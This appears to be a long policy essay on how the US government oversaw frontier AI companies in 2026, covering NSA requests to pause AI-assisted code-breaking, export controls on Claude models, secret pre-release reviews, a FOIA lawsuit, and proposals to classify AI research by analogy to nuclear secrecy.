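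Political disputes can also disrupt a voluntary arrangement. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. The dispute put the department's work with Anthropic in doubt, even though it was unrelated to whether Claude might reveal nuclear secrets.

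The companies' public safety reports now contain less about nuclear risk. In February 2026, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In its September report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the weapons-related tests covered only chemical and biological weapons. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks, but gives no nuclear rating. The companies may still be testing their models for nuclear risks in secret, but the public cannot tell from these reports.

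## The NSA and AI companies in 2026

By several accounts, the NSA responded to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 by asking AI companies to stop looking for more. During the same months, the government began reviewing the most powerful AI models before release, under rules it has not published.

Officials and companies have confirmed the discoveries on the record, but almost everything the public knows about the pauses and what the NSA wants next comes from anonymous sources.

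| Date in 2026 | Event | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Anthropic publishes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme | Anthropic |
| From summer | AI companies report their progress to the government | The companies, but not the dates |
| October | Anthropic pauses code-breaking research | Anonymous sources only |
| November | Google's research nearly stops | Anonymous sources only |
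| By November 30 | OpenAI pauses some of its work | Anonymous sources only |
| December 2 | The government announces the discoveries and urges a faster change of codes | The NSA and two other federal offices |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say their models found the weaknesses | Both companies |
| December 6 | Axios and Reuters describe the government's requests and the NSA's proposals | Anonymous sources only |

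### From publication to private reports

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

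Each additional bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 quintillion times easier.

Open cryptanalysis worked as it is supposed to in this case. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack put no one's messages at risk, and the news site PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

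Publishing a flaw is riskier when the code is already in use, because attackers can read about it long before everyone has replaced the code. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google went privately to the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. They said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

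VandeHei does not identify his sources. The companies have since confirmed that they reported weaknesses, but they are keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so the claim that the talks began in the summer depends on his account.

### The pauses

*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story.

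Three days later, Reuters also named Google in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It cited two anonymous people who said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

These accounts do not quite match. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. A small team working with the NSA is also different from a standstill, though both could be true if the companies stopped their open-ended searches and let a few people continue under supervision.

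Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement of December 5. They wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which may mean some testing continues or may only describe their usual policy.

Anthropic also published research on post-quantum cryptography on November 30, when it had supposedly been paused for at least a month. It may have finished the work earlier, or the pause may not have covered that kind of research.

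A request to stop research goes further than the voluntary review of the 1980s, in which the NSA only asked academics to show it their papers. It more closely resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's request in the 1960s that four companies end their private centrifuge work. However, those companies held government permits, and no one has described a similar legal tie for the AI companies' code-breaking research.

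### What the government announced

The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in their December 2 *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that they had assessed the danger "in consultation with these technology companies". The reassurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat therefore reflected, at least in part, the judgment of the companies that had made the discoveries.

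The NSA sounded more worried in a separate press release that day, which described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The two messages are compatible if, as cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested, an attack exists but costs so much that few organizations could carry it out. This reading fits what the companies reportedly told the government about computing power.

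Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for a faster change of codes. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

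Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, independently confirmed the discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling it "new" and "valid". He too saw no immediate threat.

### What stayed secret

The government and the companies have not publicly named the affected codes or explained the attacks, but they have told some people more. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had received a briefing on something serious and could not yet give all the details.

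Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that anyone who spoke publicly would risk losing access to information about the biggest event in their field. If he is right, that risk may keep experts quiet as effectively as a legal penalty.

Outsiders have tried to work out the secret from the NSA's advice. Matishak and Martin report that the agency told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some commonly used to secure websites. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the methods to be removed with those the NSA still allowed as a stopgap. He concluded that one widely used family of codes, based on elliptic curves of a common size, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had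 thought. He also thought the attack must work on ordinary computers, since the NSA had announced no breakthrough in building quantum computers.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusts Valsorda's judgment but reads the same list with less confidence. The NSA had already recommended the same stopgaps in earlier guidance, so they would probably have appeared in the new advice anyway. Hurst's objection is good, and the public wording cannot show whether Hurst or Valsorda is right.

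Their disagreement points to an unavoidable problem with secret warnings. Engineers need to know which codes to replace first, but an attacker can use the same information to decide where to look. Engineers could act on the NSA's list, and within hours Valsorda was using it to guess what the discovery was.

A vaguer warning also does harm. Rumors spread that Anthropic had broken the public-key system RSA, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change codes quickly. Soghoian feared that organizations would panic and rush an upgrade that could take important systems offline.

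### Why the new standards matter

A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that most of today's public-key codes rely on. *Post-quantum* codes run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that researchers believe would be hard even for a quantum computer.

Many of the new codes use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In two dimensions, it is easy to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. In hundreds of dimensions, this is extremely difficult for someone who has only an unhelpful description of the grid, but the owner of the secret key has extra information that makes it manageable.

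Anthropic and OpenAI say the new standards do not share the weaknesses the companies found, because the mathematics is different. Organizations that switch would therefore protect themselves against both the undisclosed attacks and future quantum computers. They can switch without learning how the attacks work, which is a strong case for announcing the remedy while withholding the method.

Waiting is dangerous even if nobody can use the attacks yet, because foreign governments may already be collecting encrypted data to read later (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). For example, a diplomatic message that must stay secret until 2040 is unsafe if an adversary records it now and breaks the encryption in 2035.

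The federal government was already speeding up its transition to post-quantum cryptography before the December warning. President Trump ordered a faster transition in June, and Vought (2026) sent agencies instructions on June 24 in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The discoveries made the transition more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, starting with the most critical.

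On December 3 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But NIST (2026) referred only to the research that Anthropic had "reported", which Soghoian takes to mean the company's published work and not the secret findings. The companies' own assurance is more directly relevant, but outsiders cannot check it.

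#### Testing the replacements

As HAWK showed, a code can be labelled post-quantum and still be unsafe. Anthropic's November 30 papers described a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure. Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need quantum computers of astronomical size to threaten systems in use. The attack also does not improve on the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice codes.

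Valsorda found this result slightly reassuring because it suggested that the AI companies had been attacking the new standards and that this was the best they could do. That is reasonable, but a company that had found something worse might not have published it.

The pauses could undermine this reassurance. The government is urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum codes, but if the companies have also stopped attacking these codes, some of the best tools for testing them are idle.

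### The NSA's reported proposals

Reuters' two sources said the NSA was considering rules for what should follow the pauses and had already shared them with AI companies. Geo News lists three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
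- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements, who would impose or enforce them, or how many companies they would cover. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement.

The clearance proposal is the hardest to fit into existing law. Clearances normally give people access to classified government information, and officials cannot ordinarily classify private work. A company could accept a clearance requirement in a contract, or Congress could impose one by law. If neither happened, it is unclear what would happen to a mathematician at an AI company who did the work without a clearance.

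Clearances would let the government learn who was working on code-breaking and exclude people it considered a risk. The power to exclude people would make a private researcher's career depend on an official's decision, even if the researcher never handled a government document.

The limits on users are partly in place already. Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Attackers are hard to tell from defenders, because a bank checking its own encryption may ask a model for the same analysis as a thief. A strict filter would block both. Limits on an online service also don't apply to downloaded models.

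A first look would let the NSA see findings before journals do. In the 1980s, authors sent their papers to the agency and to journals at the same time. But the NSA cannot know about a finding until somebody reports it, so the company would have to judge what counts as "significant". A cautious company might report everything and overwhelm the reviewers with minor results, while another might decide that a partial attack was not worth reporting.

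The effect of a first look would also depend on what the NSA could do afterward. Two weeks to comment would mostly give the agency visibility, whereas the power to hold a finding indefinitely would amount to suppression. The reported proposal includes no time limit and does not settle who could overrule the agency.

Reuters said a clearance requirement could be the tightest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the encryption controls of the 1990s. Those controls mostly covered products and published code, whereas the new proposals would apply to companies' internal research before there was anything to sell or publish.

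### Who should decide

In a podcast that aired on December 6, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case". He said that questions such as "who sees what when" were "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make".

Altman's wording implies that the government has already taken charge of at least some of these decisions. That is closer to an on-the-record confirmation than anything in the joint statement. He was defending government control over encryption specifically, and his reasoning does not necessarily apply to other research by AI companies.

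There is a good case for his view. A company can judge whether its mathematics is right, but it knows little about which foreign governments are collecting encrypted traffic or which military systems still use a weak code. The NSA knows much more about both. If each company decided for itself, the least careful one could also expose everyone by publishing first.

The plan to route AI cryptography research through the NSA caused unease because the agency both makes and breaks codes, according to *美国国家安全局拟对AI密码学研究设限* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Reuters story. People worried that the NSA might use a weakness for spying instead of getting it fixed. Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows whether the agency's sword or its shield is in command.

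Government officials use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh these interests and decide whether to disclose a security flaw. Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He would include people from outside the intelligence agencies in such decisions, since banks, hospitals and other users bear much of the risk.

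Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, and kept quiet to exploit them, the country lost years in which it could have replaced the codes at an ordinary pace. He offers no evidence of this. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" is slight evidence against it, though the NSA might not tell even a close ally about its best methods.

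In this case the NSA did warn the public, which is some evidence that it put defense ahead of offense. But keeping the matter quiet would have been hard once at least two companies knew.

### Rediscovery abroad

Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, supports the part of the NSA's proposals that would hold back the details of an attack on a code in use while experts assess the danger and prepare a fix. She opposes the part that would slow the research itself, because mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, although her argument about borders does not depend on it.

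Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement and added that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". If the two companies were observing a pause at the time, the remark reads like a polite objection to it.

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not.

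The best evidence for rediscovery is that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately. This is weaker evidence about other countries, since the two companies have similar models and a great deal of computing power. A foreign laboratory might need longer. But every laboratory in the world learned from the December warning that there was something to find, as Flyorov had learned from the missing fission papers in 1942.

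One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own codes by the end of June 2027, about seven months after the December 2 warning. Even the companies that know exactly what is wrong may therefore need more than twice as long as the 90-day lead, and most organizations will be slower. The comparison is rough, because a model's general ability is a poor guide to how soon someone will find a particular attack.

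Soghoian overstates his case if the NSA only wants a delay. Three months would be useful if operators spent them replacing the codes on their most sensitive systems. His argument is much stronger against permanent restrictions, because American researchers would still be waiting for permission after foreign researchers had caught up.

The benefit of keeping an attack secret is also clearer than the benefit of stopping research. Withholding the method gives defenders time, but stopping the search leaves them unaware of the next weakness, which a foreign laboratory may find first. One of Reuters' sources complained that the leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when people most wanted to know how strong the old codes were. The source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months.

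#### Theft

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China might steal the results, which is the strongest reason to pause. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

A written attack is especially tempting to steal because the thief may need only a fairly short document and some good mathematicians, while stolen model weights are useless without the computers to run them. Pausing before the document is written leaves nothing to steal, which is protection that keeping existing findings secret does not provide.

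But a pause offers little protection if a thief takes the model that could produce the document. Better security would help protect both the document and the model, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models. Giving the NSA a first look would also put copies of the findings at an agency that lost many secrets to Edward Snowden in 2013.

#### Foreign researchers

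American AI companies employ specialists from around the world. A clearance rule would force them to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said officials might classify some foreign cryptographers' work, leaving them unable to read it themselves.

That could happen only if the government gained some legal hold over the work, for instance through a contract with the employer. Foreign cryptographers might reasonably prefer to leave before that happened. If enough of them took jobs abroad, the rule would help build the foreign research that the NSA fears. It would also make rediscovery more likely, because they would take with them their knowledge of where to look.

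### The June export directive

The government had earlier used a more formal power against Anthropic. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent the company a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended public access to both models worldwide, according to the *Complaint* (2026) of Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for documents about the government's AI rules.

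Sherman wrote *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) while the directive was in force. Foreign nationals inside and outside the United States had lost access. Disclosure to a foreigner in the United States could count as an export, as it could for technical data about encryption in the 1990s. Anthropic probably shut out everyone because an online service could hardly check the nationality of all its customers in an hour and a half.

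The government acted under an export-control authority that, according to Protect Democracy, it had never used to control access to an AI model. Officials first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of "trusted partners", without publishing the partners' names or explaining how they were chosen. On June 30 the bureau lifted all export controls on both models.

The directive was in force for 18 days, which left little time for a court to examine it. A judge would have faced an unfamiliar question, since a customer who uses a model online receives its answers but never the weights. Sherman observes that export controls have worked much worse on software and data than on physical goods. This directive, however, took effect almost immediately because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled.

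### Review before release

The wider review of new models is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order directed agencies to develop a classified set of tests for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before anyone else.

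Officials would learn much more from thirty days with a working model than from a company's description of it. They could test the model on problems whose answers are secret and start repairing weak systems before the public or an adversary had access to it. But the framework is formally voluntary, and a developer could refuse.

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was finished but would not reveal its contents. The official acknowledged that its contents were unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration has shared the framework with selected AI companies. According to Protect Democracy, the administration has not identified the statute on which the framework is based.

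Protect Democracy also alleges in the complaint, "on information and belief", that OpenAI privately agreed with the government in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. Lawyers use that phrase when they think something is true but don't have direct proof.

Anonymous accounts suggest that officials intervene as well as inspect. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He compares the system to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it on the whole. He does not name the models, say what was wrong with them or cite any legal authority for rejecting one.

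The number is hard to interpret. He could be counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since Anthropic had to withdraw them in June. If so, part of the story is already public. If he means other models, the government has stopped products that most people have never heard of, and the companies have not objected publicly.

Such refusals are hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework. Companies may agree to the government's requests because they depend on its goodwill. Anthropic had already seen the president order agencies to stop using its technology in February, and the June directive showed how quickly officials could cut off its customers. After that, a company would think carefully before rejecting a request to delay a model, or to pause code-breaking research in October. But no account of the pauses describes an explicit threat, and the companies may simply have agreed that the danger was real.

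### The lawsuit for the rules

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued all four in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. The group wants the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

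The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July. It collects companies' reports of security flaws and decides which to deal with first, which gives the government another way to see what private researchers have found. Executive Order 14409 called for the clearinghouse, but the government has not named a statute that authorizes it. Participation is voluntary, and companies that share information rely on a 2015 law that protects them from liability.

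Protect Democracy argues that secrecy prevents the usual checks on officials from working. Congress cannot oversee a program without seeing its terms, courts cannot review actions they cannot identify, and a company left out of the trusted partners cannot find out why. The group also points out that independent researchers who test AI models do not know what the government is already testing for.

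The government has a fair argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, and an adversary could learn which abilities worry officials most. Protect Democracy accepts this and is not asking for the classified tests or thresholds. Publishing the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or how to appeal, seems much less likely to help an adversary.

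Even a complete victory would leave major questions unanswered. The case is about access to records, so the judge would not have to decide whether the government may reject a model. The NSA is not a defendant, and the requests predate the reported pauses and the proposed rules on code-breaking.

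## Which arrangements could work for frontier AI

The government's 2026 reviews of AI models depend on companies agreeing to take part. Most of the older arrangements depended on something the researcher already wanted to do, such as patent an invention, publish a paper or sell a product abroad. An AI company can invent a better way to train models, and profit from it for years, without doing any of these.

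### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What triggers notice | Who judges the danger | What the government sees | Penalty for refusal | Outside review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | A contractor or grantee thinks the work is sensitive | The responsible agency | Work with a formal tie to government | Reprimand, suspension or loss of access | Appeals panel | None |
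| Nuclear secrecy | Nothing automatic | Energy Department, then a judge | Whatever someone sends in | Injunction or prosecution | Courts | For revoked patents |
| Nuclear invention reports | Making a useful invention | Energy Department | A complete description within 180 days | Possible prosecution, no award | None built in | Discretionary award |
| Patent secrecy orders | Applying for a patent | Defense agencies | The full application | Prison, a fine or loss of the patent | Appeal within government; courts on compensation | Available but hard to win |
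| NSA review of cryptography papers | The author's choice | The NSA | Manuscripts before publication | None | Advisory committee of five | None |
| Encryption export licenses in the 1990s | Wanting to export | State or Commerce, with NSA advice | Products and some source code | No license; prosecution for exporting anyway | Constitutional lawsuits only | None |
| Nuclear testing of Claude | Anthropic's agreement | NNSA | The model's answers | None known | None known | None known |
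| Review of AI models before release | The developer's agreement | Federal agencies | A working model up to 30 days early | None stated | None known | None known |
| The NSA's proposed first look | Finding a significant weakness in a code | The company, then the NSA | The finding | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The arrangements with the harshest penalties don't give officials the best view of what they oversee. The government could ask a court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article, but it had the article only because a professor and the magazine's editor sent it in. Review before release has no stated penalty, yet it lets officials use the product itself.

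Only the nuclear reporting rule and the NSA's proposal apply as soon as a researcher makes a discovery. Under the other arrangements, a researcher who does nothing further with a discovery usually has no reason to contact the government.

### What the older arrangements relied on

Officials in these earlier cases could say in advance what they were looking for. Breit's committee wanted papers about fission, and the NSA wanted papers about cryptography. A weakness in a widely used encryption method is also fairly easy to recognize, so a rule about AI-assisted code-breaking could have a reasonably clear scope.

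Training methods are much harder to define. The same method might help a company build a translation service, a drug-design tool or a model that breaks into computer networks. A rule covering all research that makes AI more capable would cover most of the field. Executive Order 14409 avoids this difficulty by relying on tests of what a model can do, but those tests don't show officials how the company trained it.

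The NSA also knew whom to ask, because a few dozen researchers wrote nearly all the papers. Far fewer companies work at the frontier of AI than in the field as a whole, and only three reportedly made the progress on code-breaking that alarmed the NSA in 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that companies around the world built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 while governments built two, though "notable" is a broad label. It added that governments had no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how.

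The government can easily find those few companies, but it would have more trouble finding everyone who could catch up after learning a more efficient training method. If training needs only a tenth of the computing power it did before, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computers can do what the leader used to do.

Secrecy is also more useful when others are slow to discover the same thing. Hydrogen bombs spread slowly, perhaps mostly because they require uranium and specialized factories. AI research mainly needs computers and skilled engineers, which several companies already have.

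Reviewers in the earlier cases understood what they were reading. The NSA could judge a cryptography paper, and NNSA experts can judge a chatbot's answer about bombs. Probably no federal agency knows as much about training frontier models as the companies do. CAISI tests finished models, but to check a claimed saving from a new training method, it would have to train models with and without that method. Small trials would be affordable but might not show whether the saving holds at full scale.

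Finally, AI companies often keep their methods as trade secrets, so they have little to patent or submit for review. University researchers still publish, and companies publish some of their work, so a revived review of papers would cover some research. But it would tend to miss the most valuable methods, which are probably the ones the government most wants to know about.

### A tenfold saving that nobody publishes

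Suppose an American AI company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation and does not plan to publish the method. The company can now do a $1 billion training run for about $100 million, or spend $1 billion to get a model that would previously have cost $10 billion.

According to a commenter on the forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects gains in training efficiency to become vital national security secrets. The researchers who know them would then become part of a secretive government project.

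Under most of the arrangements, however, the government would not hear about the method at all.

| Arrangement | Would the government learn of the method? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Only if the work has a formal tie to government | When the researcher reports it |
| Nuclear secrecy and invention reports | No, because the method is not nuclear | Never |
| Patent secrecy orders | No, because the company files no application | Never |
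| NSA review of papers | No, because there is no paper | Never |
| Export licensing on the 1990s model | Only if the rules cover the method and the company wants to share it with a foreigner | Before the transfer |
| Nuclear testing of Claude | No, because the testers look for nuclear secrets | Never |
| Review of AI models before release | Perhaps indirectly, from the finished model | Up to 30 days before release |
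| The NSA's proposed first look | No, because the method does not break codes | Never |

The company's engineers know on the first day. A foreign intelligence service with access to the company's computers could know within the week, and competitors may learn when they hire one of the engineers.

Review before release comes closest to informing the government, but it could come late. Suppose the company takes 120 days to build a model with the new method, gives officials their 30 days to review it, and releases it on day 150. If a rival independently discovers the method on day 90, officials first see the model 30 days later. They would learn what the model can do, but nothing public indicates that the company would have to explain how it trained the model. If the company had used the method to spend less on training rather than to build a more capable model, the model might look quite ordinary.

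Monitoring large training runs doesn't solve this either. Suppose cloud companies had to report any run above a fixed amount of compute, and this developer's runs normally used five times that amount. With the new method, its runs would use only half that amount, so they would no longer be reported just as its research became more important.

### How much of a secrecy order's term is useful

Now suppose the government does find out, obtains a secrecy order and renews it for five years. If rivals rediscover the method after 90 days, the order protects a secret for about 5 percent of its term. For the rest, the company and its employees are under restrictions that their rivals don't face.

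If a thief takes the method on day 30 and gives it to a rival, the order is useful for even less of its five-year term, just 1.6 percent. The order is useful for longer if rivals are slower to rediscover the method. If they need a year, it is useful for 20 percent of its term, and if they need two and a half years, it is useful for half.

A secret also tends to last less time when more rivals are trying to discover it. If one rival would need 360 days on average, the first of four such rivals would succeed after an average of 360 ÷ 4 = 90 days, assuming that they work independently and that each has the same chance of success every day.

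Under these assumptions, the chance that the secret survives for *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/90). That is 37 percent after 90 days and less than 2 percent after a year. If a thief would also succeed in 90 days on average, the secret's expected life falls to 45 days.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the share of the term is a poor measure of an order's value. Engineers could spend 90 days replacing a broken code, but 90 days' warning of a cheaper training method is less clearly useful because there is nothing to repair. An order's value also depends on who rediscovers the method, since another American company that keeps it secret has not given it to a foreign government.

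Patent reviewers have about six months to decide whether to impose a secrecy order. At that pace, an order would come about 90 days after rivals had the method, too late to protect it.

The company in this example also intended to keep its knowledge secret, so an order against publication would change little. Most of the benefit would have to come from better security against theft and from limits on what departing employees can share.

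### The case for classifying AI research

Congress could try to close the gap by making some AI research secret by law. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine how courts would treat such a law.

Mark and Scher compare computer chips to the material in a bomb and better algorithms to nuclear science. If the government controlled only finished models, someone else could read the research and build an equally dangerous one. They would therefore pair a licensing system for models with a classification system for research. Congress would let certain agencies classify particular kinds of AI research, including private work, and people who published it would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information.

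The Atomic Energy Act is their model because it covers private research and lets officials release information later. They are cautious about how well it has worked, writing that its success "may be indirect". Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no one outside a government has been widely reported to have one. But a terrorist group would need uranium or plutonium as well as a design, so its failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that secrecy kept the design from it.

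#### The First Amendment

The main constitutional problem is stopping someone from publishing. Mark and Scher call an order to do so a classic prior restraint, and they expect courts to require proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. As of September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI and found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. They therefore advise against blanket bans on research.

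A working attack on encryption would probably meet this test more easily than a training method. The government could demonstrate the attack to a judge in a closed courtroom, whereas a training method harms nobody until someone uses it to build a dangerous model and then misuses the model or loses control of it.

Mark and Scher think licensing models would fare better in court than classifying research, if the law includes safeguards such as prompt decisions and judicial review, which Judge Patel found missing from the encryption export rules. They rely partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop a group from training two designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution, without having to show that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts may accept less certain dangers as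 a reason to restrict models. The comparison is imperfect because that training would have gone directly to two named organizations, while a developer who posts model weights offers them to everyone.

The First Amendment also matters less for trade secrets. A professor who wanted to publish would have a strong reason to challenge a classification law in court, but a company that already hides its methods would not. Such a law could therefore govern company research for years without a court deciding whether it was constitutional, much as the Atomic Energy Act has.

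#### Authority and speed

Mark and Scher found that no agency had the authority to classify AI research or block the release of models, and that only Congress could grant it. They cite two Supreme Court decisions. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of its own powers. Still, the export directive of June 2026 suggests that officials can do a lot under an old law before a judge has time to intervene.

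Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible" standard to follow. The Atomic Energy Act names a physical subject, but a law against "dangerous AI research" would leave the agency to decide almost everything. The difficulty of defining that research would therefore be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defense, lets the government compel disclosure of information, and officials might use it to make computing providers report large training runs. Mark and Scher do not think it would support a ban on releasing models or a system for classifying research. President Biden relied on the Act for a 2023 executive order on AI, which nobody had challenged in court by the time it was revoked.

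Even with authority from Congress, an agency might move too slowly. White House review of a significant rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the final 60-day review.

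One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI rules from most of the usual rulemaking steps, such as public comment. Existing law has exceptions for military matters and emergencies. Judges accepted one of these exceptions for a 2003 rule, made without public comment, that kept people considered security risks from holding pilots' licenses. Exemptions would let the agency act faster, but public comment is one of the few ways outsiders can point out a bad definition before it takes effect, and a classification program would already get less outside scrutiny than most programs.

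Mark and Scher admit that enforcement would be harder than it is for nuclear secrets, because people can share AI research and start using it from a personal computer. They mention Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty after secret military documents spread through chat rooms in 2023. His case shows that classification can fail even when the government owns the information and chooses who may see it. AI research, by contrast, would begin on company computers, among people the government had not vetted.

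### The dispute over nuclear analogies

The proposal to copy the Atomic Energy Act depends on AI being enough like nuclear weapons for similar rules to work. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

She finds it useful to compare the head of an AI company to an American president. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the company head can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, so in both cases a single person has enormous responsibility.

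But Gibbons points out that a nuclear launch can kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model causes harm later, when people use it maliciously. She quotes two other experts who wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose technology that users can improve.

This is a good objection to treating AI models as nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act keeps information away from the public, while AI companies make money by giving the public access to their models. The objection is weaker against classifying training methods, which customers don't need to see. Mark and Scher's separate rules for models and research partly reflect this difference. Gibbons doesn't oppose government involvement, and wants to create space and time for the government to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

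In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a Chinese-language column in Caixin, the historian Adam Tooze objects to comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. He argues that AI is unprecedented because a technology with such great geopolitical effects grew out of the private sector, specifically the search engine and advertising business. The government controlled the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so officials had a detailed view of the work from the start. With AI, they have to get that view from companies.

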